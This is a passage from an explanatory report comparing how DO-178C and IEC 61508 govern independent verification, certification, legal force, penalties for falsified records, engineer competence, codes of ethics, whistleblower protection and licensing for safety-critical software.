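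The third edition of Part 3 refers to this specification and clarifies the requirements for formal methods in every phase. IEC circulated a draft for voting in February 2025 and registered the final text on 1 June 2026. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November, but IEC still listed the edition as in development in the middle of that month. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects it to appear in early 2027. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current.

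In the 2010 edition, the analysis of how the software could fail is part of the functional safety assessment. The new edition moves it to the design of the architecture, under the name "software failure analysis". If engineers realise at that stage that the shutdown software might act on an old pressure reading, they can add a time stamp to each reading before anyone has written the code. The 61508 Association's guide already calls for software engineers to study the hazards of their top-level design and turn what they find into new safety requirements.

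The new edition also adds requirements for regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that the change has not broken anything else. If they corrected the averaging routine, for example, they would test again whether the valve closes in time.

The third edition incorporates a separate 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. It also distinguishes SIL from SC more clearly. A binding annex contains the new rules for offline tools, such as compilers and test tools. A new technique table covers management activities that continue throughout the life cycle, including traceability, which the 2010 edition treats separately in each phase. Part 1 of the new edition clarifies how far the standard covers AI and human factors.

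The 2025 draft kept Annex A as a binding guide to choosing techniques and Annex C as guidance on the properties those techniques support. The committee has therefore improved the advice on particular methods without adopting the goal-based approach that Myklebust and colleagues wanted, so developers will still have to justify departures from a list of techniques.

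## Independent checking, approval and legal force

Under both standards, developers have to convince other people that their work is good enough. In aviation, they must convince colleagues first and then a public authority, which can refuse to approve the aircraft. IEC 61508 requires an assessor, who must be more independent of the developers at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), but it does not require a public authority to approve the result.

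### Separating authors from checkers

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that makes an objective evaluation possible. In verification, a tool can replace the independent reviewer if it does an equivalent check. Some tests need independence too. The programmer who wrote the drone's altitude comparison should not write its test cases, because if they misread the requirement, they would probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

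LDRA, a supplier of testing tools, points out that Annex A of DO-178C marks each objective that needs independence. The marks spread as the software level rises:

- **Levels D and C:** only the objectives for quality assurance.
- **Level B:** also the main checks on the accuracy of requirements and code, and the measurement of statement and decision coverage.
- **Level A:** also checks on the software's architecture, the test procedures and the test results, and the measurement of MC/DC.

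At level C, programmers may therefore review their own code, although a failure of such software could injure people.

Where DO-178C requires independent verification, someone other than the developer must check the work, but that person can report to the same manager. Two programmers who share a manager and a deadline can therefore check each other's code. Each may notice what the other overlooked, but both have the same reason to hurry. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that people correct what the auditors find. An auditor who discovers that a tester skipped half the tests must be able to have them run.

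According to Rapita Systems, auditors use this authority throughout a project. They check the plans against DO-178C's objectives at the start, check that each stage has met the agreed conditions before the next begins, and carry out a conformity review of the finished software at the end. They remain employees of the developer, so their authority depends partly on whether senior managers support them when a correction would delay delivery.

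### How far the assessor must stand from the developers

IEC 61508 requires independent people to carry out the functional safety assessment, the judgement on whether the system is safe enough. The 61508 Association reproduces the minimum degree of independence for each safety integrity level (SIL).

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person or independent department |
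| 3 | Independent department or independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation |

An independent person takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that do the work. An independent organisation is also separate in its management and other resources.

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, developers should choose the more independent assessor if they have little experience with similar designs, if the design or technology is new or complex, or if few of the design's features are standard. A company that has built pressure shutdown systems for 20 years could probably use another department to assess the SIL 3 valve software from the earlier example, but a company building its first would need an independent organisation. If no standard for their industry settles the choice, developers should record their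 reason for it.

A large manufacturer's own safety group may qualify as an independent organisation, even at SIL 4, if it has its own management and budget. A firm with ten employees may have no separate departments, so it would have to hire an outsider even at a lower SIL. If one device carries out several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL determines how independent the assessor must be.

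Developers may use a less independent assessor than the table specifies if they explain why. This explanation is a weaker safeguard than the one they give when they omit a technique, because the person best placed to judge it is the assessor whose independence is in doubt.

The hazard analysis also needs an assessor, but it takes place before anyone knows the SIL. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) therefore sets how independent the assessor must be in the earlier phases, and in operation, by the harm a failure could cause. For minor injuries, an independent person is enough. For serious permanent injury or one death, which an accident with the blade guard might cause, the minimum is an independent person or department. If very many people could die, the assessor must come from an independent organisation.

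Developers often misunderstand these rules, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). On SIL 3 projects, companies reuse an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2, and discover the problem late, when the assessors are already part of the delivery team. Intertek has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells independent assessments, but the rules do change between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

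The third edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements on independence, which IEC lists among the edition's main changes. In the 2025 IEC draft, a binding annex has separate independence tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Until now, developers have had to improvise rules on independence for ordinary reviews. The 61508 Association's software guide, for instance, applies the table for assessors to people who review documents during development.

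### Four reviews of aircraft software

In aviation, the certification authority's staff or people acting for it also examine the evidence. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), an order to the agency's staff, described four reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement.

| Review | When it takes place | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Most plans and standards are complete | The plans, the safety assessment and the software level; whether following the plans would satisfy every objective |
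| Development | Typically at least half the requirements, design and code are complete | Samples of that work, the links between its stages, problem reports and quality assurance records |
| Verification | Typically at least half the verification and test data are complete | Test cases, procedures and results; structural coverage; the qualification of tools |
| Final | The final version is built and has passed the developer's conformity review | The Software Accomplishment Summary, the index of versions and any open problems |

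The middle reviews take place while much of the work remains, so developers can correct a bad habit before they repeat it in the rest. If the reviewers found that the drone's developers were not sending derived requirements to the safety assessors, the team could change its procedure and then go back over the requirements already written.

Reviewers rely mainly on sampling. They might take the drone's requirement for choosing between two threats and follow it through the design, source code and compiled program to the test and its result. They might then look at the structural coverage of a few modules and a selection of audit records. Sampling is a good way to discover that a team works carelessly, but it will miss an isolated mistake in a requirement outside the sample. The developer remains responsible for finding that mistake.

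The 2003 order also set out how to prepare for an on-site review. The review leader should contact the developer at least six weeks ahead and confirm the details in writing at least four weeks ahead. The developer should send the plans at least ten working days before the visit. At least one member of the review team should know software engineering, configuration management and quality assurance, and another should know the safety assessment and the system's requirements.

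### Recording and closing a finding

The order separated findings from observations. A finding was a failure to show compliance with one or more of DO-178's objectives, for example when reviewers saw no evidence that anyone had reviewed a requirement. An observation was a possible improvement to the developer's process, such as a clearer review form, and the developer did not have to make it before approval.

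For each unsatisfied objective, the reviewers had to record what they did and why the evidence fell short. They also had to list every item they examined, with its version and date, so someone could reconstruct their reasoning years later. The developer could respond at a closing meeting or some days afterwards. The FAA had six weeks from the review to send a report with the required actions.

Before approval, reviewers also had to see that the developer had dealt with software problem reports and outstanding actions. Rapita Systems describes a stricter practice, in which the final review confirms that the developer has resolved all earlier findings and observations to the authority's satisfaction. A developer could therefore have to act on observations, which the 2003 order treated as optional advice.

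The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which replaced the earlier order, describes two inspections during certification that guard against an aircraft flying with software other than the approved version. Before a system test that counts towards certification, an inspector confirms that the developer took the correct files from the controlled library and followed the approved instructions for building and loading the program. Before an official ground or flight test of the aircraft, an inspector watches the software being loaded or checks the manufacturer's record of the loading. The part and version numbers must match, and the program must start successfully.

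### How the FAA decides how much to look at

The four reviews were never compulsory for every project. The 2003 order allowed the FAA to combine them or add others, and gave its staff a scoring sheet for deciding how closely to follow a project. Its 25 criteria included the developer's experience, past software problems and the novelty of the design. The maximum score was 212 points, and a higher score meant less FAA involvement.

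| Score | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | High | High | Medium | Low |
| 80 to 130 | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Above 130 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

High FAA involvement typically meant at least two on-site reviews and little delegation. Medium involvement meant at least one on-site review, with most of the work done from documents. At the low level, the FAA might make no visits and read few documents. An experienced developer of level C software could gain approval without an FAA engineer visiting the project.

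Some criteria are easy to check, such as the number of DO-178B projects a company has completed, but others require a judgement about people. The scale for the "authority, autonomy, and independence" of the FAA's representatives runs from "none" through "self-starter" to "outgoing". An outgoing engineer may still give way to a manager, so a high score is poor evidence of independence. The order also told staff to consider their workload and travel budget, so two equally dangerous systems could receive different amounts of attention.

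In April 2017 the FAA removed the detailed description of the four reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews" (*Software Approval Guidelines*, 2017). Order 8110.49A, issued in 2018, kept this change. Under that order, the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's experience. The scoring sheet is now only an example that staff may use.

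Because the FAA can vary how closely it reviews each project, it can spend its time on an inexperienced company or an unfamiliar technology instead of repeating the same visits everywhere, but people outside the project can infer less from its approval. Someone who knows that an aircraft has level A software knows which objectives apply to that software, but not how many of them an FAA employee has examined.

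### Designees and company units

Designees do much of the checking. US law allows the FAA to delegate this work to qualified private individuals, who make findings on its behalf. A designated engineering representative may be an employee of the applicant or an independent consultant. Under the 2018 order, designees with the proper authority may conduct on-site and document reviews. They may also approve the version of the software that will undergo official tests, by signing a statement that it complies with the regulations.

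Under the 2003 order, the FAA delegated more when it was less involved in a project. At the high level of involvement, designees could typically only recommend that the FAA approve a document. At the low level, they could approve everything except the opening plan, the PSAC, for which they made a recommendation.

Rules issued in 2005 created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a unit within a company instead of appointing each person separately. The company selects and manages the unit's members, usually its own employees, who make findings for the FAA within limits the agency sets.

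The case for delegation is that the FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every drawing, test and line of code, and that the people who know a new system best usually work for its manufacturer. A designee on the project can also raise a problem on the day it appears, while a visiting official might not see it for months.

The same closeness creates a conflict of interest. Designees owe the FAA an honest finding, but their employer pays them, and an unfavourable finding may delay a programme worth billions of dollars. A consultant known for being strict may lose work. The FAA's reviews are partly meant to catch such problems by monitoring designees. Under the old scoring sheet, however, the FAA was less involved when designees had high scores, so it had fewer chances to check whether they deserved them.

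After the two crashes of the 737 MAX, for which the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It made several changes for manufacturers of large aeroplanes:

- The FAA must approve the individuals whom a manufacturer selects for its ODA unit.
- FAA staff act as advisers to members of the unit, who can speak to them directly.
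- Supervisors who interfere with a member's work for the FAA can face civil penalties.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has itself reviewed and validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

The last change addresses assumptions about pilots, which can affect the software level. The other changes protect individuals from pressure, but the manufacturer still pays their salaries. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and furloughs.

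### What a functional safety assessment adds

The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) explains how the corresponding judgement works in industry. It concentrates on IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plant, but also gives the IEC 61508 definitions. The standards use four terms for different kinds of checking. The examples below apply them to the blade guard.

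| Kind of check | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A piece of work meets the requirements set for it | The code reads the cover switch every 20 milliseconds, as the design specifies |
| Validation | The finished system meets its safety requirements | The blade stops within one second when the cover rises 5 millimetres |
| Functional safety audit | People followed suitable procedures | An authorised person approved the change from 8 to 5 millimetres |
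| Functional safety assessment | The system achieves the necessary safety | A hand cannot reach the moving blade through a gap of less than 5 millimetres |

Validation has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier discussion of requirements. Under IEC 61508, the assessor must make the final judgement on whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. Confirming only that all the documents exist would be an audit rather than an assessment.

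IEC 61511 suggests five stages of assessment. The first comes after the hazard analysis and safety requirements, the second after the design, and the third after installation and validation. The fourth comes once the plant has some operating experience, and the fifth when someone modifies the system or takes it out of service. Above all, an assessment must take place before the hazard is present, for example before anyone fills a vessel with gas.

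Many plant operators arrange only the assessment immediately before start-up. In the 61508 Association's view, this saves no work and leaves the project to rebuild whatever was wrong. Late assessment also puts the assessor in a difficult position, because adding a missing requirement, which would have taken an hour at the first stage, may now mean postponing the plant's opening.

The 61508 Association suggests a process in which the assessor prepares checklists and meets the project team, and a team member then gathers the evidence for each item. The assessor examines the evidence clause by clause, discusses any gaps with the team, writes a report, and recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

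The assessor makes a recommendation, but IEC 61508 does not itself give the assessor legal power to keep a plant closed. That power lies with the owner, a regulator, or a customer whose contract requires a favourable report. But an owner who opened a plant despite a recommendation to reject it would leave a damaging document for investigators if an accident followed.

Assessors also depend on cooperation from the people they judge. Both sides must approve the assessment plan in advance, which prevents later arguments about scope but gives managers a chance to narrow it. The 61508 Association describes assessment as a collaborative effort and suggests that if a team becomes defensive, the assessor may need to be "less critical, and more understanding and helpful". This may well bring out more information. It could also lead an assessor to soften a criticism the team needed to hear, and the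 final report would not show which had happened.

### Certificates and who pays for them

A company that sells a component for many different safety systems often wants a certificate that its customers can rely on. According to the draft third edition of IEC 61508, independent certification bodies assess conformity, and IEC takes no responsibility for their work. IEC does not issue certificates itself. Gofore gives the TÜVs, a group of testing organisations with German roots, as examples of such bodies.

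The company usually does its own assessment first, which the 61508 Association calls a necessary "dress rehearsal" for the certifier's. For assessments at SIL 3, the association also expects independent oversight of the certifier, such as accreditation by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). An accreditation body checks whether certifiers have competent staff and sound procedures, but does not repeat their assessment of each product.

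Under the association's rules, a certifier may issue a certificate only when the system meets every relevant part of the standard. If the software meets Part 3 but nobody has assessed the hardware it runs on, the certifier may issue only a report that states the gap. A customer should therefore not assume that a report, however detailed, is equivalent to a certificate.

Even a full certificate does not show that a customer's system is safe, because a SIL applies to the whole safety function. A certified pressure sensor may be suitable for a SIL 3 shutdown function, but the function may still fall short if the valve sticks or the engineers set the wrong pressure limit. Staff of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took part in meetings on the association's software guide, but the guide warns that their participation does not commit HSE inspectors to accept such an assessment as sufficient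 evidence that software is safe.

The manufacturer normally chooses the certifier and pays the fee. Certifiers face much the same conflict of interest as designees, because a company that expects a strict assessment can hire someone else. Certifiers have a reputation to protect and could lose their accreditation, but a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell a thorough assessment from a lenient one.

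Giving advice can also make it harder for an assessor to judge independently. Intertek offers to help clients plan their assessments, warns them about gaps and reviews their readiness, and can also act as the independent assessor at SIL 3 and above. Clients benefit from hearing about problems early, but an assessor who has told a company how to fill a gap will find it awkward to reject the result. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, therefore forbids certifiers to provide consultancy to their clients. Certifiers may still explain what a standard requires, though explanation can be hard to distinguish from advice.

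### Why voluntary documents bind

Neither RTCA nor IEC can make law. DO-178C has legal force because a new type of aircraft needs the aviation authority's approval. The regulations require the applicant to show that the aircraft's systems are safe, and the FAA accepts DO-178C in a circular as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing this for software. The circular is not a regulation, but a company that uses it must follow it in all applicable respects, so it cannot claim credit for DO-178C while leaving out the objectives it finds expensive.

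Guidance from the FAA (2011), written for the previous revision of the standard, let applicants propose an alternative to all or part of it if they showed how the alternative would establish compliance with the regulations. The authority may reject such an alternative after the company has spent money developing it, a risk that using DO-178C avoids. Most companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to choose the standard, even though the law does not require it.

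The freedom shrinks further once the authority has accepted the applicant's plan. If a developer promised independent review of the code and then omitted it, the authority could withhold approval until the developer did the review or justified a change to the plan.

IEC 61508 has no single approval step of this kind. In the European Union, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. Gofore points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so complying with it does not create that presumption. Some narrower standards are harmonised, including EN IEC 62061 for machinery control systems. A machine builder may therefore encounter ideas from IEC 61508 through a sector standard without ever using IEC 61508 itself.

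The standard carries more weight when regulators treat it as good practice. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. HSE treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice for process plant, so an operator who ignored it would need to show that some other approach was as good. In the United States, the rules on highly hazardous chemicals require employers to document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practices.

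Private contracts can set stricter requirements than the regulator does. A chemical company may require its supplier by contract to deliver shutdown software suitable for SIL 3, with a certificate from an accredited body. If the supplier omits the assessment, the buyer can refuse to pay or sue for breach, even if no law mentions IEC 61508 and nobody has been hurt.

After an accident, a court may also use the standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The 61508 Association presents functional safety assessment both as a way to protect workers and as evidence of due diligence that protects the owner from prosecution. The same work usually serves both purposes, but they can conflict when an assessor notices a danger that the standard's requirements don't cover, because an owner concerned only with legal protection may prefer not to have it in writing.

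The bodies that write and interpret the standards accept none of this liability. IEC disclaims responsibility for injuries and for how people use its publications. The 61508 Association wrote its software guide for the CASS Association, which makes the same disclaimer. A developer can show that it followed the accepted method, but it cannot pass the blame for a bad result to the committee that wrote the method.

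### Penalties for false statements

A system of records depends on people recording the truth. US aviation regulations forbid fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in an application for approval. The ban also covers any record kept or used to show compliance, including a false test result that stays in the developer's files. The FAA can refuse, suspend or revoke an approval for a violation.

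Criminal law adds penalties for individuals. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison. Section 38 of the same title covers fraud involving aircraft parts, including false certifications, with a usual maximum of ten years. The maximum rises to 15 years if the fraud concerns the quality of a part installed in an aircraft, and to life imprisonment if the part's failure to perform as represented causes a death.

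Manufacturers can also be punished for withholding information. The 2020 Act requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to disclose certain safety-critical information to the FAA, including information about systems that can affect the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. A manufacturer that knowingly fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Prosecutors can also charge a manufacturer with conspiracy to defraud the United States, as they did with Boeing over the 737 MAX.

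In Britain, the Air Navigation Order 2016 makes it an offence to obtain an aviation certificate by making a false representation with intent to deceive. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act makes it an offence to make a deliberately or recklessly false statement when supplying information required by law, or a deliberately false entry in a record required by law. Each offence carries up to two years in prison.

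A false IEC 61508 certificate may fall outside those provisions, because the law does not usually require a manufacturer to have one. The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, fits better. A manufacturer who dishonestly used a forged certificate to sell a controller would commit fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

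Nearly all these offences require knowledge, dishonesty or at least recklessness. A reviewer who signs a form stating that the drone's requirements are accurate, without having read them, is lying, and investigators might prove it from access logs or working hours. If the reviewer instead read them too quickly and missed the case of two threats, the form looks the same, but the reviewer has probably committed no crime.

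## Competence, personal duties and the codes of ethics

The reviewer who read the drone's requirements too quickly probably committed no crime, but did neglect a professional duty. Under clause 7.04 of the ACM/IEEE-CS software engineering code of ethics, engineers should review other people's work in an "objective, candid, and properly-documented way". An auditor can check the documents, but the review's objectivity and candor depend on the reviewer, so it matters whom the company chose. IEC 61508 requires companies to choose competent people and keep evidence of their competence, while DO-178C leaves the choice to the applicant.

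### What the standards ask of people

IEC 61508 made competence a firm requirement only gradually. In the first edition, IEC (1998) put the details in a non-binding annex, and the main text used "should" for the training, knowledge, experience and qualifications of the people involved. According to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*, competence was binding only for functional safety assessment. Since the second edition, companies have had to identify everyone who carries out a safety activity and ensure that each person is competent for it. The third edition will have more detailed competence requirements, which IEC lists among its main changes.

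These requirements are in clause 6 of Part 1, on the management of functional safety. CASS Scheme Ltd.'s *Introduction, background and guidance for completion of Part 3 of CASS32* (2015) describes the evidence a company needs. An organisation chart or similar document must assign each responsibility, and project records must show that the named people have the skills their roles require. On large projects, responsibilities tend to be missed where one company's work meets another's. For example, the supplier of the pressure shutdown software might assume that the plant's owner had checked the pressure limit, while the owner assumed that the supplier had.

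CASS Scheme Ltd. also designed a declaration in which a company describes how it manages functional safety. The safety manager signs it, and so does the chair of the board or the managing director. A self-employed engineer signs twice, once in each role. Nobody has to audit the declaration, but the national safety authority can ask for a copy. It therefore shows who accepted responsibility, but not whether they fulfilled it.

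DO-178C does not cover staff qualifications. The plans must describe how the organisation divides the work, but an applicant could meet every objective at level A without showing that any of its programmers had a degree or had worked on flight software before. This is reasonable as long as good reviewers and testers catch a poor programmer's mistakes, but review is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge.

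Other aviation rules partly make up for this. The FAA considers the qualifications and experience of each engineer it appoints as a designee. In Europe, a company that designs airliners needs approval as a design organisation, for which it must show that it has enough experienced technical staff.

### How an assessor tests competence

Much of the practical guidance comes from Britain. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), HSE and the British Computer Society (BCS) published criteria for people who work on safety-related systems in 1999 and revised them in 2007 (Sandom, 2014, *Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*). The same three bodies issued *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (HSE, 2007), which covers how a company should apply such criteria. Companies do not have to follow this guidance, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with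 the law that HSE enforces.

HSE treats attitude as part of competence. Competent people know how their equipment can fail, recognise the limits of their own knowledge and are willing to point them out. Competence also depends on the task. A programmer who is competent to write software for a car's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail, and until they do, they are not fully competent to write its software.

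The guidance includes an imaginary engineer, John Smith, whom a company is assessing for work on SIL 2 and SIL 3 shutdown systems in the chemical industry. The assessment would go roughly like this:

1. The company lists the activities in the role, such as turning requirements into a design, and sets criteria for each.
2. The assessor plans the assessment with Smith, including which criteria apply and what the result could mean for his work.
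3. Smith presents evidence. In HSE's example, he shows a design for software that controls a sequence of operations in a car plant, and identifies the safety conditions it must check at each step.
4. The assessor compares the evidence with the criteria. Smith is an experienced designer, but has no specific expertise in shutdown systems.
5. The assessor records which criteria Smith meets and in what context, any restrictions on his work, and how long the result is valid.

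HSE allows people with minor gaps in competence to work under closer supervision, so Smith might design the valve software from the earlier example while an experienced colleague checked the results. An auditor could then look for records of those checks in the project's files.

HSE warns companies not to accept a certificate in place of their own assessment. An exam taken straight after a course, for example, may show only short-term recall. Customers often want certificates anyway. The *Functional safety handbook* from ABB, an automation equipment maker, criticises clients who demand "certified engineers" without fully understanding what they are asking for. ABB nevertheless treats "competent" and "certified" as much the same thing in its own principles, probably because a certificate is easier to show to a customer than years of good judgement.

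People can also lose competence without noticing, as technology changes or they fall into bad habits. STFC's *SC40*, a safety code from a British public research body, requires functional safety training at least every five years. Auditors can easily check whether someone attended a course, but bad habits are harder to audit. HSE suggests that supervisors watch for repeated mistakes and a lack of commitment. When someone fails, managers should also consider whether that person was under commercial pressure to cut corners.

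A full competence scheme takes a lot of work. IET's *Code of Practice* (2016), which sets out the competencies and evidence expected for specific tasks, is 138 pages long. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* describe it as useful but "daunting" to many readers, and IET published a simpler framework in 2022. The association advises companies to start, then review their scheme regularly. It also points out that not everyone has to be an expert in functional safety; a technician who installs a pressure sensor, for example, has to be competent to install it.

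### Judging the judges

Assessors need qualities that are harder to document. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) lists behaviour alongside technical skill and knowledge. Assessors should have integrity, resist inappropriate influence, and recognise when someone is compromising their independence. But the group, drawn from four British professional bodies, notes that customers hiring an assessor do not usually specify requirements for behaviour. They ask for evidence of training, qualifications and experience, which a dishonest assessor could also provide.

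A British register of assessors tries to cover both. CASS Scheme Association's *The CASS Registered Functional Safety Assessor Scheme Manual* (2025) sets out five layers of evidence, from the most general to the most specific:

| Layer | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Academic and professional background | A relevant technical qualification, with professional registration or a strong CV |
| Training | At least three days of formal functional safety training with an exam, plus continued learning |
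| Practice | At least three years of functional safety work in the field the applicant wants to assess |
| Assessment | At least three assessments in that field, checked by another competent assessor |
| The CASS method | Two independently checked CASS assessments, or a detailed understanding shown at interview |

A proposer examines this evidence critically, and a referee who knows the applicant personally must vouch for their professional integrity. At least two independent reviewers then make the decision and review the registration every three years.

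Registered assessors put a personal mark on their reports to show they take responsibility for the assessment. Anyone can complain about an assessor's work or conduct, and the CASS Scheme Association can remove the assessor's name from the register. But registration is optional, so someone who loses it can continue to work as an assessor. The association deletes an assessor's file when the registration ends, which could make it hard to establish years later why the assessor left. It stresses that the scheme does not certify competence, and leaves the choice of a suitable assessor to whoever appoints one.

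### From clauses to records

Six clauses of the software engineering code cover work that DO-178C and IEC 61508 also regulate, at least in part. For each clause, the table gives the closest record or check in each standard.

| Clause of the code | DO-178C | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03: approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe | The Software Accomplishment Summary and the authority's review; no record of what any engineer believes | The functional safety assessment; no record of what the developers believe |
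| 1.04: disclose dangers to appropriate people or authorities | Derived requirements sent to the safety assessors; open problems listed in the summary | Procedures for incidents, near misses and information on hazards; known faults listed in safety manuals |
| 2.01: work within one's competence and be honest about its limits | None | Competence records for named people |
| 3.10: ensure adequate testing, debugging and review | Review records, test results and structural coverage | Verification and validation records; reasons for omitting highly recommended techniques |
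| 4.02: endorse only documents one agrees with, and either supervised or is competent to judge | Review and audit records; no check that the people who approved a document agreed with it | Approved documents and competence records; no check that the people who approved a document agreed with it |
| 6.08: take responsibility for detecting, correcting and reporting errors | Problem reports and controlled changes | A corrective action procedure and change requests |

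The code and the standards match most closely on testing, but the code requires "adequate" testing, while the standards require particular evidence, such as MC/DC at level A. All six clauses in the table also apply only "as appropriate", whereas a developer who omits a DO-178C objective must justify the omission to the authority.

Reported errors are covered nearly as well. But suppose a tester sees the valve close late in one run out of 50, repeats the run without trouble and decides not to report the late closure. This breaks clause 6.08. Without a problem report, though, the project's records look the same as if the valve had always closed on time, so an auditor has nothing to follow up.

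The code and the standards set different conditions for approval. A developer of the blade guard could truthfully state that the software cuts the power at 5 millimetres of lift, as required, while thinking that a finger would fit through the gap. Under clause 1.03, that developer should not approve the software, even if every test has passed. Under IEC 61508, the independent assessor must judge whether the system is safe. The assessor may reach the same conclusion, but only by noticing the danger or hearing about it from the developer.

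Clause 4.02 raises a similar difficulty. An engineer who disagrees with a safety report can refuse to sign it, but the manager may then find a colleague who will. The finished report needs to show only the colleague's signature. A company could record refusals and the reasons for them for an auditor to inspect, but neither standard specifically requires this.

### Duties that neither standard covers

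Engineers who follow the code may have to refuse work altogether. ACM/IEEE-CS tell managers not to ask for anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) and not to punish people who express ethical concerns (5.12). Engineers should avoid businesses that conflict with it (6.10). The closest industrial provision is HSE's advice that companies should empower staff to refuse work they have not been assessed as competent to do. John Smith could therefore refuse to design shutdown software without supervision. The advice would not help him refuse a project that he was fully qualified for but thought unethical.

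The code also allows engineers to go outside the company. They must keep information confidential only where this is consistent with the law and the public interest (2.05). They should normally raise significant violations of the code with the people involved (6.12), but if doing so would clearly be impossible, counterproductive or dangerous, they should report the violations to the appropriate authorities (6.13). Under the standards, information normally reaches the authority or an outside assessor through the company. An engineer whose manager removes an open problem from the Software Accomplishment Summary has no separate form for reporting it to the FAA.

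DO-178C and IEC 61508 provide no way to assess whether a product should exist. Under clause 1.03 of the software engineering code of ethics, the ultimate effect of the work should be to the public good, but engineers applying the two standards begin with a product that somebody has already decided to build. IEC 61508 comes closest to addressing this question because it requires engineers to consider eliminating hazards, for example by choosing a chemical process that runs at a lower pressure, but it does not require them to consider whether anyone needs the chemical.

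The Volkswagen emissions scandal involved all of these duties. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official tests and reduced emissions only during them. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recount that software engineers objected to management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The software was not a safety system, but it shows the limits of checking a program against its requirements, because perfect specification, review and testing would have made it deceive regulators more reliably.

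### Whistleblower laws

The law offers some protection to engineers who report a danger. In the United States, a law passed in 2000 forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees who report violations of aviation safety rules. Congress expressly extended the protection to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in the 2020 Act. Employees have 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them and pay their lost wages.

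Because the US law covers violations, DO-178C can help a whistleblower. If a company promised in its plan to have independent engineers review the code and then skipped the reviews, an employee can point to a specific broken commitment. An employee who thinks the approved plan was too weak has a harder case.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, as later amended, protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if there has been no violation. They must reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. They can tell their employer or, under somewhat stricter conditions, a regulator such as HSE or the Civil Aviation Authority. The conditions for going to the press are stricter still.

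Under both laws, employees usually get a remedy only after the employer has retaliated, and they may have to fight a long case for it. Neither law requires anyone to speak up. Both make it less risky to follow clause 1.04, but an engineer still needs a reason to take the remaining risk.

### Licences and professional discipline

In 2000 the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen noted in *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* that people needed no special qualifications to develop or maintain safety-critical software, unlike in more established branches of engineering. DO-178C still requires none, and IEC 61508 requires competence but no particular degree or licence.

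A licence can give an engineer more power to refuse to approve a dangerous design. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer must sign and seal the designs for many structures, such as bridges. The state board can take away the licence of an engineer who seals a dangerous design. The engineer therefore has a personal reason to resist pressure to approve one, and the employer cannot give the job to someone without a licence.

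Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. The following year ACM opposed licensing, which it considered premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. IEEE-CS disagreed and helped to develop a national exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying first offered in 2013. Only 81 people took it in the first five sittings, and the council discontinued it after April 2019.

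Few software engineers had a reason to take the exam. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, and the FAA does not require a licence for writing flight software. Software engineers can still seek a licence through an exam in a related subject, such as computer engineering. For the reasons HSE gives, a general exam would not have shown that someone was competent to design a particular shutdown system. Wider licensing could have added a public board with the power to stop a careless engineer from practising.

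Elsewhere, professional bodies have less power over individuals. ACM can expel a member who violates its code, but people don't need to be members to write software. In Britain, professional institutions can take away a member's Chartered Engineer title, though anyone may call themselves an engineer. The software engineering code also covers non-members, but no organisation can discipline everyone the code covers.

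### Experiments on codes of ethics

With so little enforcement, a code has to work mainly by influencing engineers' decisions. McNamara and colleagues tested whether ACM's general code of ethics, updated in 2018, does this. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and randomly assigned them to two groups. They told one group that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group that the ACM code was the backbone, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

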